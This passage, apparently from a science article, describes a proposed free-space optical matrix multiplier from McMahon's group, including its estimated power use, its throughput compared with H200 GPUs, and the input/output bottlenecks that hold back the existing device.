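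A single large multiplier would be a useful step towards this. McMahon's preferred design is a free-space machine that multiplies by a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix every nanosecond. With Anderson and colleagues' components, it would use roughly 200 watts for conversions and 20 watts to hold the weights. It would match the 8-bit throughput of about 100 H200s and be about 300 times as energy-efficient, which is close to the estimated ceiling for ordinary chips.

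McMahon's group has already built a free-space device that does over 500,000 multiplications in one pass of light. Because its inputs and outputs are slow, its overall performance is many orders of magnitude below that of an electronic processor. The proposed machine would need 200 times as many weights, plus 10,000 modulators and 10,000 detectors that each work a billion times a second.
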